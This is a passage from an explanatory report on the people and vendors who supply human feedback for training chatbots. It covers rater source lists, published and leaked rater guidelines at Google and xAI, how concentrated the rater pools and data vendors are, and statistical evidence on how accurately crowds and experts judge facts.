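| "Yes, it helps older people fall asleep." | Not supported | Supported |
| "There is no good evidence that it helps." | Supported | Contradicted |
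| "A recent review found a small benefit, but official advice is still against relying on it." | Second half supported | First half supported |

The first answer fails under one list and passes under the other, although both groups of raters followed the company's instructions. If 90% of the first group prefer the second answer, "no good evidence", the Bradley–Terry formula makes its reward higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 90% of the second group prefer the first answer, "yes", its reward is higher by the same amount. The company could produce this reversal with the same raters by giving them a different list.

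The third answer gives the user the most information, but neither group can confirm all of it. Raters told to mark down anything they can't verify would mark it down whichever list they used.

Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem, and nor would gold items if the designers took the answers from the same list.

Source lists can be useful. Raters often have only a few minutes for a task, and a list keeps them from relying on sites with a product to sell, such as magnesium tablets. Official pages also tend to draw on many studies, whereas a lay rater with access to journals may pick one weak trial and believe it. Lists cause problems when the permitted sources are out of date or leave out part of a dispute. A "sources disagree" label would help, as would letting raters report good sources that aren't on the list.

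### Google's published manual

Google has for years published its guidelines for search raters, who judge web pages and search results. The GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers are a separate group. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that the latest edition came out on 11 September 2025 and runs to 182 pages. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a guide for website marketers, reports that this edition was still current in April 2026 and about 16,000 raters use it.

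Google mainly asks its raters to judge a source by its qualities. In its summary of the guidelines, Google says that a health site produced by a medical institution, with content from doctors, would have a high level of what many people consider expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. In the magnesium case, the official website and the journal would probably both qualify, so a rater would have to notice that they disagree and think about why. That takes more skill than looking up a name on a spreadsheet, and different raters will reach different verdicts. But a rater can recognise a good source that nobody at Google has thought of.

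Google applies stricter standards to what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could harm a person's health, finances or safety. iPullRank's *Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines and YMYL* describes how Google widened this category in 2025 to explicitly include information about elections and voting. InstructGPT's guidelines also had a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects, but OpenAI's examples were loans, therapy, and medical and legal advice, so a rater could have treated a question about voting rules as ordinary.

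The 2025 edition also has examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called the update minor. Because of these examples, the public can read some of the standards Google's raters use to judge text written by a model. But the instructions for rating Gemini became known through a leak.

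Search rating is an imperfect comparison because raters mostly help Google test its systems, typically by comparing results from the current version of Search with those from a proposed one. Still, the published manual gives outsiders specific guidance to dispute. The documents for a July 2019 hearing of a US House antitrust subcommittee include Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019). Publishing the manual also has a drawback, since marketers study it to make their pages look trustworthy. If an AI company published a list of permitted sites, people might try to plant claims on them.

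### What xAI told its tutors

Source lists are less useful when people accept the same facts but draw different conclusions. Guidelines can still influence labels in these cases by specifying which mistakes raters should look for. *Inside Grok's war on woke* (Business Insider, February 2025) describes an example from xAI, drawing on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees.

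In a training document, xAI told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The document's definition of wokeness begins with being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". Paying attention to facts is not an error, so tutors would need to know when it becomes ideology. Without guidance on this, they would have to rely on their own understanding of a word people use in very different ways.

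xAI presents its aim as accuracy. Musk has accused other companies of letting political correctness get in the way of the truth, and Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes him as wanting "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". On this view the instruction corrects an existing bias. If raters mark down true statements because they sound offensive to progressives, telling them to watch for this should make their labels more accurate. Whether raters do so is a question for experiments on political slant.

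But even if they do, telling tutors to look for errors in only one direction can lead them to overcorrect. If Grok made 100 slanted errors each way, and tutors caught 80 of the kind they were looking for and 50 of the other kind, 20 would remain on one side and 50 on the other. It would be safer to tell tutors to look for slant in both directions and to give them examples of each.

xAI's general rules were less unusual. Its onboarding documents, as CBS News reports, said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". Grok should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. OpenAI has close equivalents of both rules in the Model Spec. The two companies even used almost the same test question. One of xAI's sample prompts asks whether it is OK to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's version in the Spec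 asks for a one-word answer on whether misgendering one person would be okay if it could stop a nuclear war. The model should answer "Yes", and both "No" and a lecture on the complexity of the issue are violations.

An outsider who saw only the general rules might struggle to tell the companies apart. The difference is easier to see in the errors that xAI told tutors to look for, but that part of the guidelines is public only because someone leaked it. The documents don't show how tutors applied the instruction or whether it changed Grok.

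A company can also decide which sources to distrust without involving raters. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's internal instructions so that it would assume viewpoints from the media are biased. These instructions, called a system prompt, are text that a developer adds to conversations with the finished model. xAI's instruction covered all news media, whereas Surge's spreadsheet distinguished between Bloomberg and *The New York Times*. A developer can delete such an instruction the same day, but to undo an instruction to raters, it may have to replace their labels and retrain the model.

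## How few people and firms supply the judgements?

The harm a bad instruction or a careless rater can do depends partly on how the work is divided. One contractor's habits matter more if that contractor supplies a tenth of the labels, and a vendor's mistakes can reach several chatbots if several AI companies buy from it. A large workforce may also be less varied than its size suggests, for instance if nearly everyone works in English or went to university. Each kind of concentration can occur without the others. For example, OpenAI now has thousands of raters, but some work through a vendor that also supplies Anthropic.

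### Five people and half the data

The clearest published figures are for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 contractors produced the data. Ten from Upwork supplied about a quarter of it, and 46 from Surge AI supplied the rest. The five most prolific contractors supplied about half of all the data.

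Such figures can be converted into an effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the labels (1/Σs², where s is a rater's share). If 56 people do equal amounts of work, they count as 56, but if one of them does nearly all of it, they count as little more than one. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

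Suppose the top five WebGPT contractors supplied 10% each and the other 51 shared the rest equally. The squares of their shares add up to about 0.055, and 1 divided by that is about 18, so the 56 contractors count as about 18 equal contributors. This is the highest number possible if five people supply half, because any inequality within either group would lower it. If one of the five had supplied 30% and the other four 5% each, the 56 would count as fewer than ten.

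OpenAI collected about 6,200 demonstrations, in which a contractor researched and answered a question, and about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, for a total of over 5,000 hours. If the top five contractors did half of each kind of task, they averaged about 500 hours each, or three months of full-time work.

Five contractors also made about half of the decisions about what was reliable or common knowledge. OpenAI asked contractors to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it. It didn't ask them to research independently whether an answer was true, because it thought this would be difficult and subjective. Only their overall verdict on the two answers was used in training, but they were supposed to give unsupported claims the most weight in reaching it.

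Anthropic's 2022 data were similarly concentrated. About 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data Bai and colleagues collected, so the effective number can't have been much above 31, however many others shared the rest. The paper's datasets total about 162,000 comparisons. The pool changed during the project, but if the same 20 people had made 80% of the comparisons, they would have averaged about 6,500 each. OpenAI has not published shares for the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors, so their effective number could be anything up to about 40.

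MultiPref, an open dataset, spreads the work more widely. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 227 raters compared 10,461 pairs of answers. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject judged each pair, so each rater gave about 184 labels on average. But to simulate how companies typically collect data, *ResponseRank* trained its reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair, so each comparison reflected only one person's opinion despite the large pool of raters.

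### Is a small pool a problem?

Concentration doesn't necessarily distort the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checked whether prolific raters dominated its averages by weighting every pair of answers equally, then every rater equally. The results differed by less than one point per category, though the check covered only 44 cases. OpenAI's reward models also predicted the choices of InstructGPT contractors almost as well when those contractors' labels were left out of the training data.

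A small pool also has advantages, because screening and monitoring raters is much easier with 56 people than with 10,000. OpenAI gave prospective WebGPT contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had all 56 contractors do the same ones to monitor agreement.

But a small pool is more vulnerable to a prolific rater who stops trying. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. In a pool of hundreds who each did roughly the same amount of rating, it probably didn't. But one of WebGPT's five most prolific raters could have spoiled about a tenth of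 the data in the same way.

### Several laboratories, the same vendors

There are no reliable public figures for vendors' market shares. Most vendors are private companies that don't name all their customers, and AI companies may buy from several of them while also employing raters directly. The best information on a vendor's size is about Mercor, because reporters obtained some of its financial documents.

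Mercor, founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These figures come from an investigation by The Information, summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so three direct competitors recruit raters through the same firm. *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (Outlook Business), citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor has only about 400 full-time staff but pays contractors more than $4 million a day.

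Other vendors also work for more than one AI developer. Surge AI supplied OpenAI with most of the contractors for WebGPT, and a few years later its workers were writing answers for Claude. Scale AI supplied contractors for InstructGPT and has long served Google and Microsoft as well, according to 茄子, though some may no longer be customers. Turing, AfterQuery, Handshake AI and Micro1 compete for the same kind of work.

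Two AI companies that share a vendor don't necessarily get the same labels. If each writes its own guidelines, the same rater could approve an answer for one company and reject it for the other. The overlap matters more when a vendor sells one finished dataset to several buyers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes Bosnia and Herzegovina's account of a Forbes investigation, reports that vendors sell such off-the-shelf datasets. It names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as working with both American AI companies and large Chinese technology groups. Their Chinese customers include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance.

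ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American vendors selling to Chinese laboratories. It describes one common product, a piece of simulated software in which a model practises a task. The software may come with a rubric for marking the model's attempts. To teach a model to make good slides, for example, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the rubric.

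If several models pick up the same taste in slides, it does little harm. But if a vendor sold five laboratories a medical rubric with an outdated drug dose, all five could train their models towards the wrong dose, and a user who compared two of the chatbots would get the same wrong answer from both. This case is hypothetical, and a laboratory might catch the error in its own tests.

The Chinese trade is large in total but small for Mercor. Forbes's industry sources estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Chinese customers accounted for only about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall about an advocacy group's report that draws on Forbes. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training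 Data Grows* reports that Mercor is planning an office in Asia and wants more Chinese model developers as clients, so the share may grow.

The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping these customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, so their founders have a commercial reason to complain, although they could still be right.

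### When a customer leaves

Mercor's data breach in March 2026 tested how much vendors and AI companies depend on each other. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews with experts. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the asking price was allegedly $1 million, less than Mercor was then paying its contractors each day. He argues that a breach at such a vendor could reveal how several laboratories develop their models. Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly over this concern.

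Accounts differ on whether Meta ended or only suspended its work with Mercor, but the work had not resumed by July. OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor said its own investigation had found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data.

Losing Meta's business hardly slowed Mercor. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and in July it was in talks about a $20 billion valuation. It had also bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

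It is harder to say what would happen to an AI company that lost Mercor. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, while they can also turn to Surge, Scale or Turing. The headline of *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), which describes Mercor as an "outsourcing" company able to hold OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat, therefore seems exaggerated. Switching would still take time, because the new raters would have to learn the guidelines, and they might apply them differently.

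Some customers also own stakes in their vendors, or may soon. Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 at a valuation of more than $29 billion. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Nvidia has discussed investing in Mercor, which it uses to help develop its open-source models.

A laboratory that buys from a vendor partly owned by a competitor has to trust the vendor to keep its prompts and guidelines private, and may leave if it lacks that trust. The owner could in theory also influence how the vendor recruits or trains raters for other customers, but no evidence has come to light that Meta has done this at Scale.

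### Where the raters come from

Nineteen of the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors answered OpenAI's survey, which also covered their backgrounds. The percentages for nationality fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree, but none had a doctorate.

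*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers describe their training, reports that 53% of these contractors were based in Southeast Asia. This appears to be a misreading, because 53% is the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the published results don't include a question on where people lived.

Anthropic's workers were a very different group, and most were in the United States. The company's demographic table covers 115 general workers and 28 select workers. About 82% of the general workers and 68% of the select workers were white. About 64% of the general workers and 71% of the select workers had a degree.

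OpenAI's pool of labellers also seems to have changed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that the labellers came from a range of countries but were more likely to be white and American. The researchers thought that, as tasks became more complex and people disagreed about what a model should do, its labellers should include members of the groups it affects.

A rater's nationality can affect judgements of fact as well as of value. A Bangladeshi is more likely than an American to notice a mistake about an election in Dhaka, and less likely to notice one about Medicare. OpenAI was aware of part of this problem, since its guidelines told InstructGPT raters that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. But the contractors had little opportunity to work in languages other than English. A classifier marked about 96% of the dataset as English, and Ouyang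 and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher.

Information about today's workforce is patchier. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to take part, so these figures may not hold for US raters in general.

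Mercor's contractors include people with established careers. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours in her regular job. She writes social-work tasks for a model, based on fictional cases, and another team reviews the model's answers. A hospital doctor in San Francisco does similar work on her days off. Bianet also mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

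Recruiting doctors and social workers should improve labels on medicine and social work. It may also make the workforce less like chatbot users, but no published survey shows by how much. Lambert's list of open questions in RLHF includes who is producing the data and how many people it takes to represent a population.

### Ten thousand raters

Current projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. If ten thousand people each supplied an equal share of the labels, the effective number of labellers would be more than 500 times WebGPT's.

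Contractors probably don't share the work equally, though. On the project that Victoria described to Bianet, new tasks disappeared within seconds, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. A system like this favours people who can refresh the page all day, so a minority of contractors may do most of the work. The number of people who see a particular subject may also be much smaller. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on her project, but her own team has 40.

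The effective number also overstates how many separate opinions a company gets, because it counts two raters as two even if they would always give the same answer. Contractors on the same project follow the same guidelines, and many have passed the same kind of automated interview. They also consult one another. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example on Slack to ask whether AI wrote it, and that the answer is usually yes.

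Companies want this consistency because it makes labels easier to learn from. But adding raters doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If the correlation between any two raters' errors were only 0.1, the average of 10,000 raters would be about as reliable as the average of ten independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the real correlation will vary with the question.

A larger pool of raters helps against random slips, unusual tastes and the occasional saboteur. It would help more if some raters came through a different vendor and worked from a separately written list of sources, because a disagreement between the two groups could then reveal a mistake that everyone in one group shared. OpenAI's experiment with held-out InstructGPT contractors couldn't reveal such a mistake, because all of them had passed the same screening and followed the same guidelines. If they had shared a misconception,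 the reward model would have predicted their choices more accurately.

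## How well do raters tell true from false?

When two raters give a claim the same label, they may both be right or both be making the same mistake. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that every comparison they made had a right answer, that each contractor chose it with probability p, and that they made their mistakes independently. Two contractors then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

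agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The contractors' 73% agreement rate is equally consistent with each being right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time. Few pools of raters are wrong that often overall, so agreement is usually some evidence of accuracy. It is much weaker evidence on questions where a false answer is popular, and weaker still if the raters share their mistakes.

### What more raters can fix

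Condorcet's theorem describes what a company gains by asking several people instead of one. The majority of five raters is right if at least three of them are. If each is independently right 70% of the time, the chance of this is

(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A majority of 25 such raters would be right 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the claim is a common myth, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%.

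Both results depend on independence, which raters may lack even if they never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, language or method. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Misleading evidence can then mislead the whole panel. For raters, the shared evidence may be a list of permitted websites or the first page of search results.

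Suppose that all raters believe the same falsehoods on 20% of items. On the rest they err independently and are right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right on 79% of items, compared with 84% if all their errors were independent, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. Yet these raters would look better on a check of inter-rater agreement, because any two of them agree on about 83% of items, compared with 58% for the independent raters.

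*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As a group grows, the share of items its majority gets wrong approaches the share on which shared circumstances make a typical member more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough group will therefore outvote a misconception held by a third of the pool, but one held by two thirds limits the group's accuracy however large it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that huge groups are infallible untenable, but calls it plausible that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

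*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when AI models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote. People may share fewer mistakes than models trained on much the same text.

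Majority voting improves human raters' accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through the research site Prolific to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The raters had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90%.

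Shared mistakes are the most likely reason for most of the shortfall, but the gap doesn't measure them exactly. The researchers counted ties as "inaccurate", which will have lowered the majority's accuracy. They also judged verdicts against labels from other people, whom the paper describes only as "high quality human raters", and some of those labels may be wrong.

### Working out who is reliable

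A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid–Skene method tries to improve on this by estimating each rater's reliability, even when nobody knows the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the method to 1979, when Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The method gives each rater a table of error rates. For true-or-false claims, the table records how often the rater marks a true claim as false and a false claim as true. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps, which a computer repeats until the numbers settle:

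1. Estimate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to labels from raters with low error rates.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those probabilities and update the rater's error rates.

It may seem circular to judge raters by labels that come from the same raters, but their disagreements do contain the necessary information. Take three raters who err independently, and equally often on true and false claims. A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Let e be a rater's edge over guessing, or 2p − 1. For any pair, the product of their edges equals twice their agreement rate minus 1, which gives

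- e_A × e_B = 0.48
- e_A × e_C = 0.16
- e_B × e_C = 0.12

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e_A² = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means that A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. (Raters who were wrong at these rates would produce the same disagreements, so the method also has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.)

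Estimates of rater accuracy can change whether a claim is judged true or false. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a label from a rater who is right 90% of the time makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of that label. A label from a rater who is right 60% of the time makes them only 1.5 to 1. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all give the opposite label, since their labels together reach odds of 7.6 to 1.

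Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. When annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels from three annotators per item, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. In another simulation, without the two bad annotators, the advantage was 3 to 3.5 percentage points. This imbalance in errors is relevant to fact-checking because a trusting rater approves false claims more often than they reject true ones.

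But Dawid–Skene also relies on independence. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the model treats raters' responses as independent once the true label is given. In another invented example, A is right 90% of the time, as before. B and C believe the same falsehoods on 20% of claims and are independently right on 95% of the rest, so each is right 76% of the time overall. They agree with each other on 92% of claims, and each agrees with A on 71%. From these agreement rates, the method would estimate:

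| Rater | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 73% |
| B | 76% | 96% |
| C | 76% | 96% |

Rater A is the best but now looks like the worst, because A keeps disagreeing with two people who agree with each other. A company that used these estimates to decide which raters to keep would dismiss A.

Knowing the raters' true accuracies wouldn't solve the problem. If two raters are each right 76% of the time, the formula gives their shared answer odds of 10 to 1, narrowly more than A's 9 to 1, because it counts their shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. Dawid–Skene picks the wrong label in that case even with the correct error rates for each judge.

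A company can reduce this risk by estimating which raters tend to make the same mistakes, or by including some claims that someone outside the pool has checked against different sources. On those claims, A would score higher than B and C.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best-known test of whether groups of ordinary people can replace professionals comes from news fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected, many because they looked likely to be false or misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. The 1,128 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and spent about 36 seconds on each rating.

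The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49.3% of the articles, and all three differed on 8.7%. On a more detailed accuracy score, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones.

Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When laypeople could see an article's publisher, the average rating from a group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. Without the publisher's name, a group of 12 reached 0.57. Neither correlation differed significantly from the 0.62 between fact-checkers. When 22 laypeople could see the publisher, the correlation rose to 0.66. Ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90.

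This is an impressive result for half a minute's reading, but the comparison favours the crowd a little. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, whereas the 0.62 is the correlation between individual fact-checkers. An average is less noisy than a single opinion, so it is easier to correlate with. If a fourth fact-checker had agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, that person's scores would have correlated with their average at about 0.72, slightly higher than the correlation for 22 laypeople.

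Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each day's articles, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. The researchers then grouped the Americans' answers into crowds of up to 25 people.

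In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, the researchers compare the two studies and report that a professional matched the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Simple crowd votes stayed below 63%, or reached 64% when only people with high political knowledge were included. The best machine-learning models, which used the crowd's answers as input, reached 68% on a set of articles where professionals scored 69.4%.

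Godel's team point to three differences that could explain why their crowds did worse:

- All their articles came from low-quality sources known for false stories, while Facebook's selection also included mainstream news. Their own unpublished work suggests that people judge mainstream news better.
- Their stories were at most three days old, and fact-checking organisations had often not covered them yet. Many of the articles in the other study were months or years old.
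- Their respondents received the full article instead of the headline and opening lines.

The benchmark may matter too. Godel's team compared both the crowd and the individual professional with a panel's most common verdict, so their crowds didn't have an easier comparison.

A rater who checks a chatbot's answer about the boiling point of ethanol has an easier task than the people in either study, because the answer was settled long ago and is in reference works. A rater who checks an answer about yesterday's election rally is in much the same position as Godel's respondents. A company might therefore get good labels from generalists on settled facts but poor ones on recent news.

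Accurate judgments also require enough raters. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one label, so there were no other raters to correct a mistake. Selecting better raters can partly make up for small numbers. In the Facebook study, choosing people with above-average political knowledge, or with a stronger tendency to reason analytically, roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers. With a crowd of 26, the same selection made no significant difference.

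### Errors in a confident voice

Both news studies asked people directly whether an article was true. Many raters instead judge a whole answer, which may have a pleasant, authoritative tone and contain a factual error among several correct sentences. Hosking and colleagues measured how much the tone matters. Their figures below are the percentages of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

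| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the opposite. If the researchers were right, crowdworkers caught at most about one in ten errors in authoritative answers and about one in five in normal ones.

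The researchers are an imperfect standard, because they designed the experiment and expected tone to matter. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels. They also marked a smaller sample than the crowdworkers did, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. But bias in the researchers' marking would have to be very large to account for a gap of 2.2% to 24.6%.

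Raters' general impressions also affected their marks. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked it as factually wrong more often, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall view of an answer first and then find errors to match. If so, they would also be more likely to miss a wrong date in a fluent answer.

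The crowdworkers nevertheless agreed fairly well with one another about factual errors. In the first part of the study, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A company that checked only agreement might have been satisfied with them.

Raters may also give little weight to the errors they notice. A separate group of crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered this score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Training a model on such scores would discourage refusals more than mistakes.

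### How much better are experts?

Experts should be less easily impressed by a confident tone, but few good studies compare them with generalists. The crowdworkers in the DeepMind experiment differed from the reference labels on about a quarter of sentences, which suggests that better raters would help. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 American crowdworkers to classify texts and found that language models consistently agreed with the study's human coders more than the crowdworkers did. The coders also agreed with one another less on harder tasks. This is only indirect evidence about truthfulness, because classifying a text by a set of definitions is a different skill from checking facts. A stronger test would give the same AI answers to specialists and generalists and compare both groups' judgments with independently established answers.

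There is better evidence on how often experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. For each case, usually two physicians decided whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Neither differences in physicians' strictness nor medical questions without a settled answer appear to explain most of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was no more likely in cases that other physicians had tagged as medically ambiguous than in cases tagged as having no uncertainty.

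Missing context or an ambiguous question, however, more than doubled the odds of disagreement. A user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning that they take a blood thinner. One physician could pass an answer that says it is safe for most adults, while another could fail it for not asking about other medicines. Neither has made a medical mistake, and adding a third physician would not supply the missing information.

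Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the answer predicted it well. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but this result is weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. About 70% of HealthBench's criteria concern what a good answer should do rather than plain facts. Physicians would probably agree more often on a fact such as a drug's maximum dose.

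Professional fact-checkers have the same problem. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* warns that they are prone to error and bias, and recommends publishing estimates of their reliability. From their work with three fact-checkers, Allen and colleagues conclude that nobody should use one fact-checker's ratings as the ground truth for training a model. This applies to other experts too. If two physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases, a company that pays for only one opinion will often get a label that another physician would have reversed.

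### Time and training

Even a good rater needs time to check facts. The fact-checkers in the Facebook study had up to half an hour per article. The Prolific workers in the DeepMind experiment could search online, but they completed a rating about every two and a half minutes. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the rates they paid, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on two answers and also had to check for several other kinds of error. That may be enough time to look up one doubtful date, but not to check every claim in both answers.

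Workers on commercial projects also complain about time. Many employers set an estimated time for each task, and in a survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with such a limit said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Most respondents also said they lacked adequate training for some of their tasks, so some probably had to learn an unfamiliar subject in the same short time.

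Waiting for work may add to the pressure. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who has waited an hour without pay has a reason to get through the next batch quickly, especially if they are paid per task.

The survey reports workers' own assessments, and a union has an interest in publicising bad conditions. It also did not measure how many labels were wrong. But the complaint about time fits experiments in which people with a few minutes per answer missed many errors.

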